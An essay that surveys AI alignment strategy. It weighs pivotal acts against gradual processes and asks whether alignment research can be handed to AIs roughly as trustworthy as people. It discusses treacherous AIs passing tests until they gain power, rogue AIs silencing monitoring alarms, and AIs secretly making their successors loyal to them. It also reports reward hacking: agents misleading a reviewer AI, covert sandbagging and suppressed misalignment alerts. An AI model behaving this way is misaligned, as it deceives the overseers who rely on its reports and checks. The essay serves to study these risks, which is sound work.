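Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might behave, doubts that future AI systems will be enough like today's for today's good behaviour to matter. He argues that people are decent largely because of innate social drives. We find it rewarding when a friend is happy or when we imagine that people we admire would approve of us, even when nobody is watching. A language model has no such drives, but it imitates the writing of people who have them. Byrnes expects the most powerful future AIs to learn mainly by trial and error, in pursuit of their own rewards, rather than by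 imitation. They would therefore treat people as means to an end unless their designers built in something like human social drives.

If Byrnes is right, today's models could pass every test of human-level alignment and we would still learn little about a superintelligence. His argument depends on a forecast about how developers will build AI, and so far the leading systems still begin by learning from human writing. But developers now add a lot of training that rewards success at difficult tasks, and Phan and colleagues link this training to cheating. The more developers use such training, the more relevant Byrnes's warning becomes, even if the basic design of AI never changes.

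Carlsmith complains that people often treat the failures of current AIs as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the successes as evidence that it is easier than they feared. Probability theory supports him, because if failing a test would lower your confidence in a method, passing it must raise your confidence. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that current methods give AIs a lasting good character. You also think a new model has a 90 per cent chance of passing a year of testing if they do, and a 60 per cent chance if they don't. If the model fails, your confidence in the methods should fall to 20 per cent. If it passes, your confidence should rise, though only to 60 per cent.

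A pessimist could reply that a treacherous AI would pass the tests as reliably as a good one until it had enough power to win. Both would then have a 90 per cent chance of passing, and neither a pass nor a failure would be evidence of whether an AI was treacherous. The pessimist therefore could not use the attack on Hugging Face as evidence of treachery, though it could still be evidence that developers can't yet control precisely what their training produces.

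## Choosing the least demanding pivotal act

Nobody can yet show that an AI is trustworthy enough to be given great power. One response is to look for the pivotal act that requires the least power and trust but would still stop anyone else from building a lethal AI.

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the term more broadly as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. This includes actions that either settle the outcome or drastically raise the chance of a good one.

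Arbital keeps the definition narrow because people are tempted to defend any worthwhile project by pointing to some small effect on AI risk. It gives the example of a sealed AI that can only produce proofs of theorems chosen in advance, which a simple program then checks. This AI would be very safe and would advance mathematics, which is useful for alignment, but other companies would go on building dangerous AIs. Curing cancer is not a pivotal act for the same reason. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, most people picked up the term from context and never read the definition.

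Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace appears, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a bad one. Raising the chance that the ace is red from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, even though the game would go on, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

A pivotal act therefore doesn't have to stop rival projects directly. In another of Arbital's examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives each copy more than a year of thinking time every hour. The copies would still have to solve the alignment problem, but they would no longer be racing the rest of the world.

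### The rule of minimality

Arbital's *Minimality principle* is that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that would stop later AGIs from destroying the world. Danger here depends on the thinking the AI has to do, not on how alarming the plan looks. Dismantling machinery might look worse than writing persuasive articles, but writing the articles might require the AI to understand human minds well enough to manipulate them.

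The rule also applies to how the AI works. Developers might routinely let it search for strategies within one field, but require permission before it searches across every field at once.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed in September 2021 about which tasks are least dangerous. Ngo suggested asking an AI to make faster progress on alignment than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than asking it to design microscopic machines, because an AI working on alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in detail, while an engineering AI could avoid both. Ngo replied that solving intellectual problems seemed safer than acting in the world, since an AI trained mainly to make predictions might understand a great deal without pursuing goals of its own. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its builders call the task.

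Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to build self-replicating microscopic machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs. He uses it to show roughly how much power is needed, and doesn't recommend doing it. The machines would have to work all over the world, in conditions too complicated to foresee, so aligning an AI to do this would be needlessly hard. He told Ngo that he had an easier act in mind that was also politically unacceptable, but he didn't name it, so nobody else can judge how much easier it would be.

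### Whether a weak act could be enough

Yudkowsky expects only a few groups to have AGI for the first three months to two years after its invention. After that, too many will have it for all of them to hold back. A pivotal act must therefore stop people who don't want to be stopped and who are about as capable as those trying to stop them. He argues that if people could do this without AI, they could do it now, and nobody has found a way. So the AI must work out something that people can't, which means they can't fully check its plan. An AI that capable could also kill them. He concludes that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe.

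If people can't do a job now, it doesn't follow that the job takes superhuman thinking. Some jobs may need only ordinary ability, but more of it than anyone can hire. Others may be impossible now only because governments won't agree to them. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *ARCHES*, argues that an AI company will probably develop other surprising abilities before AGI. It could show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation. One commenter added that a shock such as Covid-19 can change politicians' priorities without making them cleverer, so people with a plan ready can achieve things that were impossible before.

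Shah replied to Yudkowsky that partial measures raise the level of ability at which failure becomes fatal, perhaps far enough that an AI could carry out a sufficient act before reaching it. Yudkowsky believes that every act anyone has proposed requires ability above that level. Besides having an AI only state plans, developers might make it reason within set limits, or aim for properties of the plan itself, such as deference to its user.

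Suppose, for illustration, that *f* is probably about 100 on some scale of ability and *a* about 120. Suppose also that the two uncertainties are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 15.

| Situation | Average *f* | Average *a* | Chance that *a* is below *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special measures | 100 | 120 | 17% |
| Partial safety measures raise *f* | 115 | 120 | 41% |
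| Political agreement also lowers *a* | 115 | 105 | 68% |

In this example, measures that would certainly fail against a superintelligence still more than double the chance of a safe opportunity. But if *a* were always exactly 20 points higher than *f* without these measures, raising *f* by 15 would achieve nothing, because it would still be below *a*. The dispute is therefore largely about how closely an AI's ability to save the world is tied to its ability to destroy it.

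Yudkowsky thinks useful and dangerous abilities are tied very closely. He told Ngo that nobody can build a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones. He told Shah that an AI that only states plans is no more use than a rock unless its plans are strong enough to save the world, and that plans that strong are dangerous in human hands too.

Ngo replied that evolution hardly selected human brains for doing science, so it should be easier to build an AI as good at science as Einstein than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but thought people would overestimate how far science can be separated from other abilities. He said an AI at a very low human level, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

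In later comments, Shah described AIs that look for good strategies much as people do in an ordinary argument, without considering world conquest as a way to win it. He thought such AIs might become capable enough to set up stable regulation of AI development before they became dangerous. A critic objected that people already search that hard for strategies and still can't set up such regulation. Shah agreed that one mind reasoning at a human level would not be enough, but the objection is much weaker against a very large number of such minds.

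### Four kinds of task

Tasks differ in how much ability they require, how much harm an AI could do by betraying its operators, and how thoroughly people can check the work. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Task | Ability needed | Trust needed | How far people can check it | Whether it would end the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman engineering, such as machines that melt GPUs | Far above human | Extreme | Hardly at all | Probably, if it works |
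| Technical research | Human level and above | High, if later AIs depend on the results | Partly | Only if developers use the results in time |
| Verifying an international halt to AI development | Human level or below | Moderate, if people make the decisions | Largely | Only while states keep to the agreement |
| Defence against other AIs | Close to the attackers' level | High, because the AI needs wide access | Partly | Perhaps only for a time |

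The work that people can check most easily tends to be the least useful. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. An AI might find the proof by combining a huge number of shallow patterns, and a simple program could check it. He told Ngo that if an AI that only proved theorems could save the world, building one would become the obvious priority. But nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would save the world. Microscopic machines might save it, but an AI would have to specify where to place trillions of atoms, and no person could check what they were all for.

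Some research tasks require a much more capable AI than others. Yudkowsky told Shah that an AI able to supply a complete textbook from the future would be powerful and deadly, while one that helped review the literature would be safe and useless. Shah mainly had in mind the assistant that labels another AI's internals. Yudkowsky said that if researchers could test 60 of his ideas for such tools, about three might work. But he thought that seeing an AI plan to kill people would not tell anyone how to build one that didn't. Shah answered that developers could also train an AI on the situations in which it misbehaved.

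Verifying a halt is the least demanding act for an AI. Human inspectors could visit data centres and count chips, while an AI searched satellite images and electricity records for sites the inspectors had missed. People could also check the AI's reports. Suppose it clears 1,000 sites and lies about 20 of them. If inspectors revisit 100 sites at random, they have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of the lies. If it lies about only one site, the chance is 10 per cent. Spot checks would therefore probably miss a single lie, and one hidden site might be enough for a catastrophe.

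The hard part of a halt is political, and a more capable AI would not necessarily make it easier. Arbital classes a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline case of a pivotal act. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that if the powerful groups all hold back, they only gain time, unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. Even so, this task does well on his own test, which is to ask why people don't start the job now. They could start now, and each improvement in AI would make the checking easier.

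Defence need not involve attacking anyone. A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* asked why a safe AI could not protect people from other AIs by deploying vaccines, deterring attacks and helping rivals compromise. The first safe project might also have a growing lead, though the commenter later acknowledged that less cautious projects could overtake it because safety takes time and money.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch describes a more forceful defence, which he calls an "AI immune system". The whole internet would become much more secure, and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. He offers it as a simplified example that would need many improvements.

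Commenters disagreed about whether a rogue AI could hack such a system. One pointed out that engineers can already build computers that are effectively impossible to hack, by fixing the code permanently, refusing all outside programs and severely restricting input and output. Another replied that a detector of rogue AIs could not be built that way, because it would have to examine vast amounts of data from unsafe machines and its makers would have to keep updating it. A rogue AI might therefore silence the alarm, or move to computers the pulses could not reach.

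False alarms would also be dangerous. If the system checked 10,000 data centres every hour and wrongly raised the alarm once in a million checks, it would attack about 88 data centres a year by mistake. Some of them might be in a rival country with nuclear weapons. Human confirmation would prevent many of these mistakes but slow the response to a real attack.

### What "marginally better than humans" allows

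An AI slightly more capable than people in general could do research, help verify a halt and find weaknesses in software, especially if a developer ran many copies. It could not design machines far beyond the understanding of human experts, or hold off a much more capable attacker.

If "marginally better" refers to the AI's intentions, the AI is suited to work that people of ordinary honesty already do well when others inspect it. It could examine records or run experiments that others repeat. It should not have sole control of a worldwide shutdown system, because nobody knows how a typical person would behave with that power.

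An AI that is slightly better than people at one decisive task might find hidden data centres or repair security holes. Such an AI could do parts of verification and defence, but not open-ended research and engineering, which need many abilities at once.

If the phrase means only that the world is slightly safer with the AI than without it, almost any useful work qualifies. But most such work would improve the odds too little to be a pivotal act, like raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent.

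### When the easier task is the better choice

The minimality rule assumes that people know which acts would be enough. When they don't, they have to weigh the chance that an act is enough against the chance that the AI completes it safely.

Suppose a developer can choose between two tasks. Task A is ambitious, such as building machines that disable every dangerous AI project. The AI has a 0.3 chance of completing it safely, and if it does, there is a 0.9 chance that this ends the danger, so the overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Task B is more modest, such as helping to verify a halt. The AI has a 0.9 chance of completing it safely, but then there is only a 0.4 chance that this ends the danger, so the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Task B is the better choice, and would still be better if that 0.4 were any number above 0.3.

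Task B looks even better when we consider what happens if the tasks fail. Suppose that failing to complete either task safely would kill everyone.

| Outcome | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| The danger ends | 27% | 36% |
| The AI completes the task safely, but the danger remains | 3% | 54% |
| Catastrophe | 70% | 10% |

Let *r* be the chance that people survive in some other way if the danger remains. The total chance of survival is 0.27 + 0.03*r* with Task A and 0.36 + 0.54*r* with Task B. If *r* is 0.2, the chances are about 28 per cent for Task A and 47 per cent for Task B.

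The developer could also try one task after the other. If there is time for both and the result of one doesn't affect the other, trying Task B first gives a 51 per cent chance of ending the danger. Trying Task A first gives only 28 per cent, because an unsafe failure at Task A leaves nobody to try Task B.

The harder task can still be the better choice. Suppose Task B's chance of being enough falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Its overall chance of success is then 18 per cent, and the danger remains in another 72 per cent of cases. Task A is now better than Task B if *r* is below about 13 per cent. Yudkowsky would put *r* very low, because he expects another company to destroy the world soon afterwards. Someone more hopeful might reject Task A altogether, because the chance of survival if the developer does nothing is *r*, which is better than Task A if *r* is above about 28 per cent.

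Human-level alignment would probably help more with Task B than with Task A. Task B keeps the AI under inspection and limits its power, while Task A would give it powers that no person has ever had.

### Objections to dramatic action

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch criticises the idea that the first company with safe AGI should use it to shut down all the others by force. It might do this by hacking them, destroying their hardware, running mass media campaigns against them or threatening them. Critch agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denies that the company must therefore stop them itself, since it could persuade others to help.

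He also argues that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. The company would have to hire people who were willing to break into other companies' property. Its rivals would fear an attack, race harder and take more risks. Once the company had a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. He thinks humanity should have devices that can shut down dangerous hardware in an emergency, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to build them.

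One commenter replied that supporters of pivotal acts are much more pessimistic about persuading governments, not making a logical mistake, and that telling them something is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't convince the United Nations to do it. Another defender distinguished a policy that is unlikely to *cause* a disaster from one that is unlikely to be *followed* by a disaster. When American regulators restricted Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, extra procedures might make a careful AI project safer while letting a reckless one overtake it.

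The same defender argued that even a 10 per cent chance of needing a pivotal act is a good reason not to make the subject taboo. Suppose a company's preparations would raise the chance of success in those cases from 10 to 40 per cent, improving humanity's overall chances by 3 percentage points. If they also frighten rivals into adding 5 points of risk in the other 90 per cent of cases, they reduce humanity's overall chances by 4.5 points, and the company should not make them. But public discussion of possible acts is much less threatening than a company's plan to carry one out. The defender's argument is therefore a good reason to allow discussion, but a weaker reason to let a company prepare to act alone.

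### Many small steps

Another critic objects that the idea of a pivotal act makes people look for heroic actions, although complex systems rarely become safe that way. Nuclear power stations are mostly safe because engineers add many layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't lead to another, even though armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor. The critic challenges readers to name any pivotal acts in the past three billion years, and gives perhaps a 2 to 5 per cent chance that a deliberately planned one will be the solution to AI risk.

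A defender answered that AGI is new, so the lack of earlier examples is weak evidence, and that people can't tell from a general rule against heroism when they have reached an exception. Another participant was less attached to the term but observed that many plans sound helpful but would never end the danger.

Small steps can together greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but only if they affect its main source. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent, and each of 30 steps removes a twentieth of the remaining risk. The risk falls to about 11 per cent, although no single step was pivotal. Now suppose that 40 of the 50 percentage points come from the chance that somebody eventually builds a lethal AI, and that none of the steps affects this. The same 30 steps then reduce the total only to about 42 per cent. Arbital's strict definition is useful for identifying plans that leave the main danger untouched,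 but it can also lead people to dismiss small steps that would be enough together.

### Pivotal processes

Critch's alternative is a *pivotal process*, in which many institutions together bring about a change as large as a pivotal act. Different states and companies might design the devices for the immune system he describes, install them and secure their own networks. He thinks this would be safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because nobody would seem to be trying to change it alone. He admits that it would require solving very difficult coordination problems, and he doesn't predict success.

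Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. He asked whether the plan included killing political leaders who opposed it, and who would control the drones. He said he chose burning all GPUs as his example to be frank about how frightening such plans are. Another defender of pivotal acts welcomed the idea of processes but worried that extra layers and participants would make flaws harder to see.

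Yudkowsky's questions apply to any system that shuts down other people's computers by force. They apply less to a process that governments join voluntarily, though it would still have to deal with governments that stayed out. A commenter described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Either would be enough on its own if it were unlimited, but any realistic plan needs some of both. Wider political agreement reduces how capable the AI must be and how much people must trust it.

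Dividing the work can also limit the harm that one bad AI could do. Suppose five states each run one part of a shared defence, and each state's AI independently has a 5 per cent chance of betraying it. If the defence fails only when at least three AIs betray it, the chance of failure is about 0.1 per cent. Copies of one model would not give this protection, because they could all betray it together. If one betrayal is enough to bring down the defence, five independent AIs have a 23 per cent chance of failure, so dividing the work would increase the risk.

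## Handing alignment research to AIs as trustworthy as people

Developers could give alignment research to the first very capable AIs. In a handoff, people give AIs the main responsibility for making more capable successors safe. Developers would then have to align only the first generation themselves, and that generation would not need to be superintelligent.

Jan Leike is hopeful about handing alignment research to AIs. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he doesn't think researchers are ready to align systems smarter than people. But he thinks it would be "much easier" to build a model that is as good as researchers at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.

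### How a handoff would work

The basic plan has four steps:

1. Developers train AIs that are about as capable and trustworthy as good human researchers.
2. They test the AIs' ability and honesty, for example by seeing whether the AIs can reproduce findings that the developers left out of their training data.
3. The AIs work out how to align a slightly more capable generation, then train it and test it.
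4. The new generation does the same for its own successors, and so on up to superintelligence.

The safety researcher Joshua Clymer described two versions of this plan in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*. In the first, developers start with AIs they could trust with any amount of power. These AIs would pass what Clymer calls the "god emperor test", meaning they would keep democratic institutions in charge even if they could rule the world themselves. He thinks most people would fail this test, including ethical ones. A college friend who seemed kind told Clymer that he would, if given the option, kill everyone and replace them with matter designed to feel as much pleasure as possible.

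Clymer's second version starts with AIs that reliably follow instructions only on research tasks. Suppose developers can trust an AI with projects that would take a human expert 12 months. They ask it to build an AI they can trust with 24-month projects, and that AI then builds one for harder projects in other fields, such as diplomacy. An AI that could pass the god emperor test might appear only at the end. The plan works only if the 12-month AI can build a trustworthy 24-month AI.

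Clymer suggests two ways for a weaker AI to check a stronger one. Many copies of the weaker AI could work together to assess one long project. They could also train the stronger AI on problems whose answers they already have, such as forecasting questions about past events.

An ordinary researcher's conscience might be enough in the second version, because the AIs would mostly face familiar work and limited temptation. But they could still try to seize power by secretly making their successors loyal to them. Clymer replies that to do this they would have to disobey instructions on a task much like the ones in their training, whereas an AI commanding an army would be in an entirely new situation. This is a good reason to expect an honestly obedient AI to stay obedient, but it doesn't justify trusting an AI that has only pretended to obey, since building a successor might be the opportunity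 it was waiting for. Clymer accepts that early AIs might scheme like this, but thinks nobody can be confident that they will.

### Whether the first AIs would be easier to align

In a 2025 online exchange, a supporter of handoffs agreed that people would find it hard to align a vastly superhuman AI directly, but argued that AIs just capable enough to take over the research might be much easier to align. These AIs would need to avoid scheming and keep trying to do what people wanted on open-ended work that was hard to check, but their values would not have to be perfect.

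A critic replied that nobody knows how to give any AI, weak or strong, a specific goal. This is a serious problem if the first AIs must have exactly the right values, but less so if they only have to follow instructions on familiar kinds of research. A weaker AI also has fewer ways to take over, and people can check more of its work.

The critic also thought that an AI could not make real progress on alignment without being dangerously capable. Yudkowsky makes the same objection to weak pivotal acts. In their book, he and Soares argue that an honest AI of merely human-level ability would admit that it couldn't solve the problem either. They say that only an AI cleverer than humanity's geniuses could solve it, and that nobody should trust such an AI until someone has solved alignment.

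Clymer answers that no single AI has to be a genius. Thousands of AIs that can each do a year's research might together achieve more than any genius, and he doubts that copying a trustworthy researcher a thousand times would make the copies want to take over. A commenter on his essay objected that a year of original research requires general reasoning. An AI capable of that could also ask why it follows instructions and what it might do with more power. People can ask these questions without becoming tyrants, but an AI only roughly as trustworthy as a person might not always reach a reassuring answer.

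### The chance that every generation stays aligned

Small risks add up over a long chain of handoffs. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of staying aligned, the chance that ten in a row do so is about 60 per cent. If the failure rate starts at 5 per cent and halves with each generation, the chance for ten generations is about 90 per cent (0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 and so on). The table also includes a failure rate that rises by a quarter each time, as it might if each generation were harder to check than the last.

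| Failure rate | Five generations succeed | Ten generations succeed | Twenty generations succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| Starts at 5% and halves each time | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Starts at 5% and rises by a quarter each time | 65% | 15% | 0% |

If the failure rate halves with each generation, the length of the chain hardly affects the total risk, and about half of that risk comes from the first generation. Developers would then have good reason to spend most of their effort on that generation. If the rate stays the same or rises, even a very low failure rate in the first generation doesn't make a long chain safe.

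Christiano gives a reason to expect the failure rate to fall. He argues that an AI doesn't have to be perfectly corrigible at first, because a roughly corrigible one will help its operators find its remaining faults and will try to make its successors easier to correct. He calls this a "basin of attraction", because such an AI would tend to move towards better alignment, as a ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Clymer makes a similar argument for AIs that follow instructions.

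A simple model shows how much depends on this self-correction. Suppose each handoff adds one unit of error to an AI's values. If each generation also removes half the error it inherits, the total never rises above two units, however long the chain. If the AIs remove none of it, the total reaches 10 units after ten handoffs. If each generation instead increases the inherited error by 20 per cent, the total reaches about 26.

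An AI will correct only the errors it recognises. If its idea of honesty is slightly wrong, it may use that idea both to write its successor's training data and to mark the successor's tests, in which case the successor would inherit the fault and still pass. An AI could also deliberately hide a fault to keep its own goals. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites OpenAI reports on covert underperformance in safety research and on the suppression of alerts from systems that monitor for misalignment.

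Another commenter on Clymer's essay doubted that solving one alignment problem does much to solve the next. For example, a method that stops an AI from inventing facts may not stop it from flattering its users. The commenter compared alignment to computer security, where engineers fix old holes but keep adding features that create new ones. Clymer expects checking to keep pace, because more capable AIs can do more of it. But more checking will not produce a basin of attraction if all the checkers miss the same problems.

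### Whether anyone could grade the research

A handoff could fail even if no AI tried to sabotage it. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AIs that don't scheme but make mistakes nobody notices. Before each handoff, researchers must estimate how likely the next generation of AIs is to be scheming. They can't safely find out by giving it real power and watching what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how strong that evidence is.

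Experts can be wrong about such questions for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carried light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Researchers who wrongly judged an AI to be safe might not get a chance to correct their mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs' errors to be harder to spot than human ones. When training rewards an AI for work that people approve of, the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss. AIs also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. If AIs also design the measures of success, a flaw in one measure could affect all later research that relies on it.

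A large amount of evidence can also seem stronger than it is. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that a new AI is scheming, and then read ten papers whose results are each twice as likely if it isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. If they all depend on the same assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one paper, it falls only to 33 per cent. AIs with the same weights and training are especially likely to share assumptions.

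Yudkowsky's example of this problem is a grant-making foundation that wrongly believes AGI is decades away. The foundation holds essay contests to discover its mistakes, but its judges keep awarding the prize to people who say there is even less to worry about. If the foundation trained an AI on these decisions, the AI would learn to reassure the judges rather than tell them they were wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible solutions. Developers could train AIs on easier questions and hope that their skill carries over to the hard ones, but it would be difficult to tell whether it had. They could also break a hard judgement into parts for people to assess, for example by having two AIs debate it. Some of the parts would still be hard to judge, and existing methods don't deal well with evidence that shares hidden assumptions.

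Human alignment research has many of the same weaknesses, so a handoff might still be safer than leaving the work to people who can't keep up. Developers also don't have to hand over everything at once. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers trusting AIs fully on some tasks while keeping control of others.

Testing the AIs before a handoff is also unreliable at present. Anthropic says its pre-release checks did not reveal the severe misalignment it later found while investigating its security incidents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes another case, in which Anthropic's automated tests missed severe misalignment in an intermediate version of a model that had a strong tendency to join in a simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. A developer who relied on these tests could have handed alignment research to a badly misaligned AI.

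### What AI researchers achieved in 2026

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August 2026 by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared their results. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, and kept one test of each kind of misbehaviour hidden from the agents.

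The agents reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, and their highest-scoring methods also improved results on the hidden tests. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. Anthropic puts the figure for deception at 85 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers.

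Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people was uneven. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method but could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents' methods also lowered scores on a test of following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them, which matters for a plan that relies on AIs to follow instructions. The check on general abilities was too imprecise to rule out drops of that size.

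The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that others might.

One of their experiments resembled a single handoff. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. Anthropic's released version, which had received full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. This result is promising for one handoff in a series, but people had chosen the ten problems and how to measure them.

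A training method that works on a small model may not work on a large one. In an earlier Anthropic study, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model with feedback from a weaker one. They recovered 97 per cent of the performance the strong model would otherwise have lost, while two human researchers recovered 23 per cent. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the best method made no statistically significant difference to one of Anthropic's production models.

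Open-ended research has proved much harder. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble its training data. For each question, an agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model, and the researchers who wrote the original paper then graded its work.

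The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computer systems and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent planned to explore ideas for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal would work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

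Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results. The agents seem to have lacked good judgement more than honesty, so making them as trustworthy as human researchers would not have been enough. The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had similar problems.

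Both this study and Anthropic's August study mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes largely from the tasks. The agents in Anthropic's study could use a score to check whether a method had worked, while those in the other study had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. A later version of Anthropic's paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

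Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. He expects that AIs can do much of the experimental work, but thinks designing good tests is conceptual work. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, proposes starting with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then using the results to help automate conceptual work safely. The 2026 studies suggest that AIs can already do some of the work in Carlsmith's first stage, but provide little evidence about the second stage.

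### Whether the AIs would finish in time

AIs as able and trustworthy as good human researchers might still fail to solve alignment before someone builds a misaligned superintelligence. Clymer imagines 10,000 copies of the best researchers working at ten times human speed. In six months, each copy could do only five years of consecutive thinking. If the solution required eight years of steps that each depended on the one before, the copies would need almost ten months, and adding more copies would not shorten that time.

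Clymer accepts that this could be a problem. He suggests that the AIs could help arrange a short national or international pause, since a year of automated research might be worth more than ten years of human work. A short pause would be much easier to agree on than the decades-long halt MIRI wants, but governments would still have to enforce it.

Automation might also make it harder for alignment research to keep up with capabilities research. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* argues that AIs will probably speed up capabilities research much more. One reason, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, is that developers train AIs on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and capabilities research has more of these tasks.

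Suppose that making superintelligence safe requires three more years of alignment research at human speed. If AIs make alignment research three times faster and capabilities research ten times faster, the alignment work will take one year. But capabilities will advance by ten years' worth in that year, compared with three years' worth if people had done all the research. Developers could avoid this by assigning most of their AIs to alignment, but competition gives them a strong incentive not to. AIs that reliably followed instructions would work just as hard on capabilities if their operators told them to.
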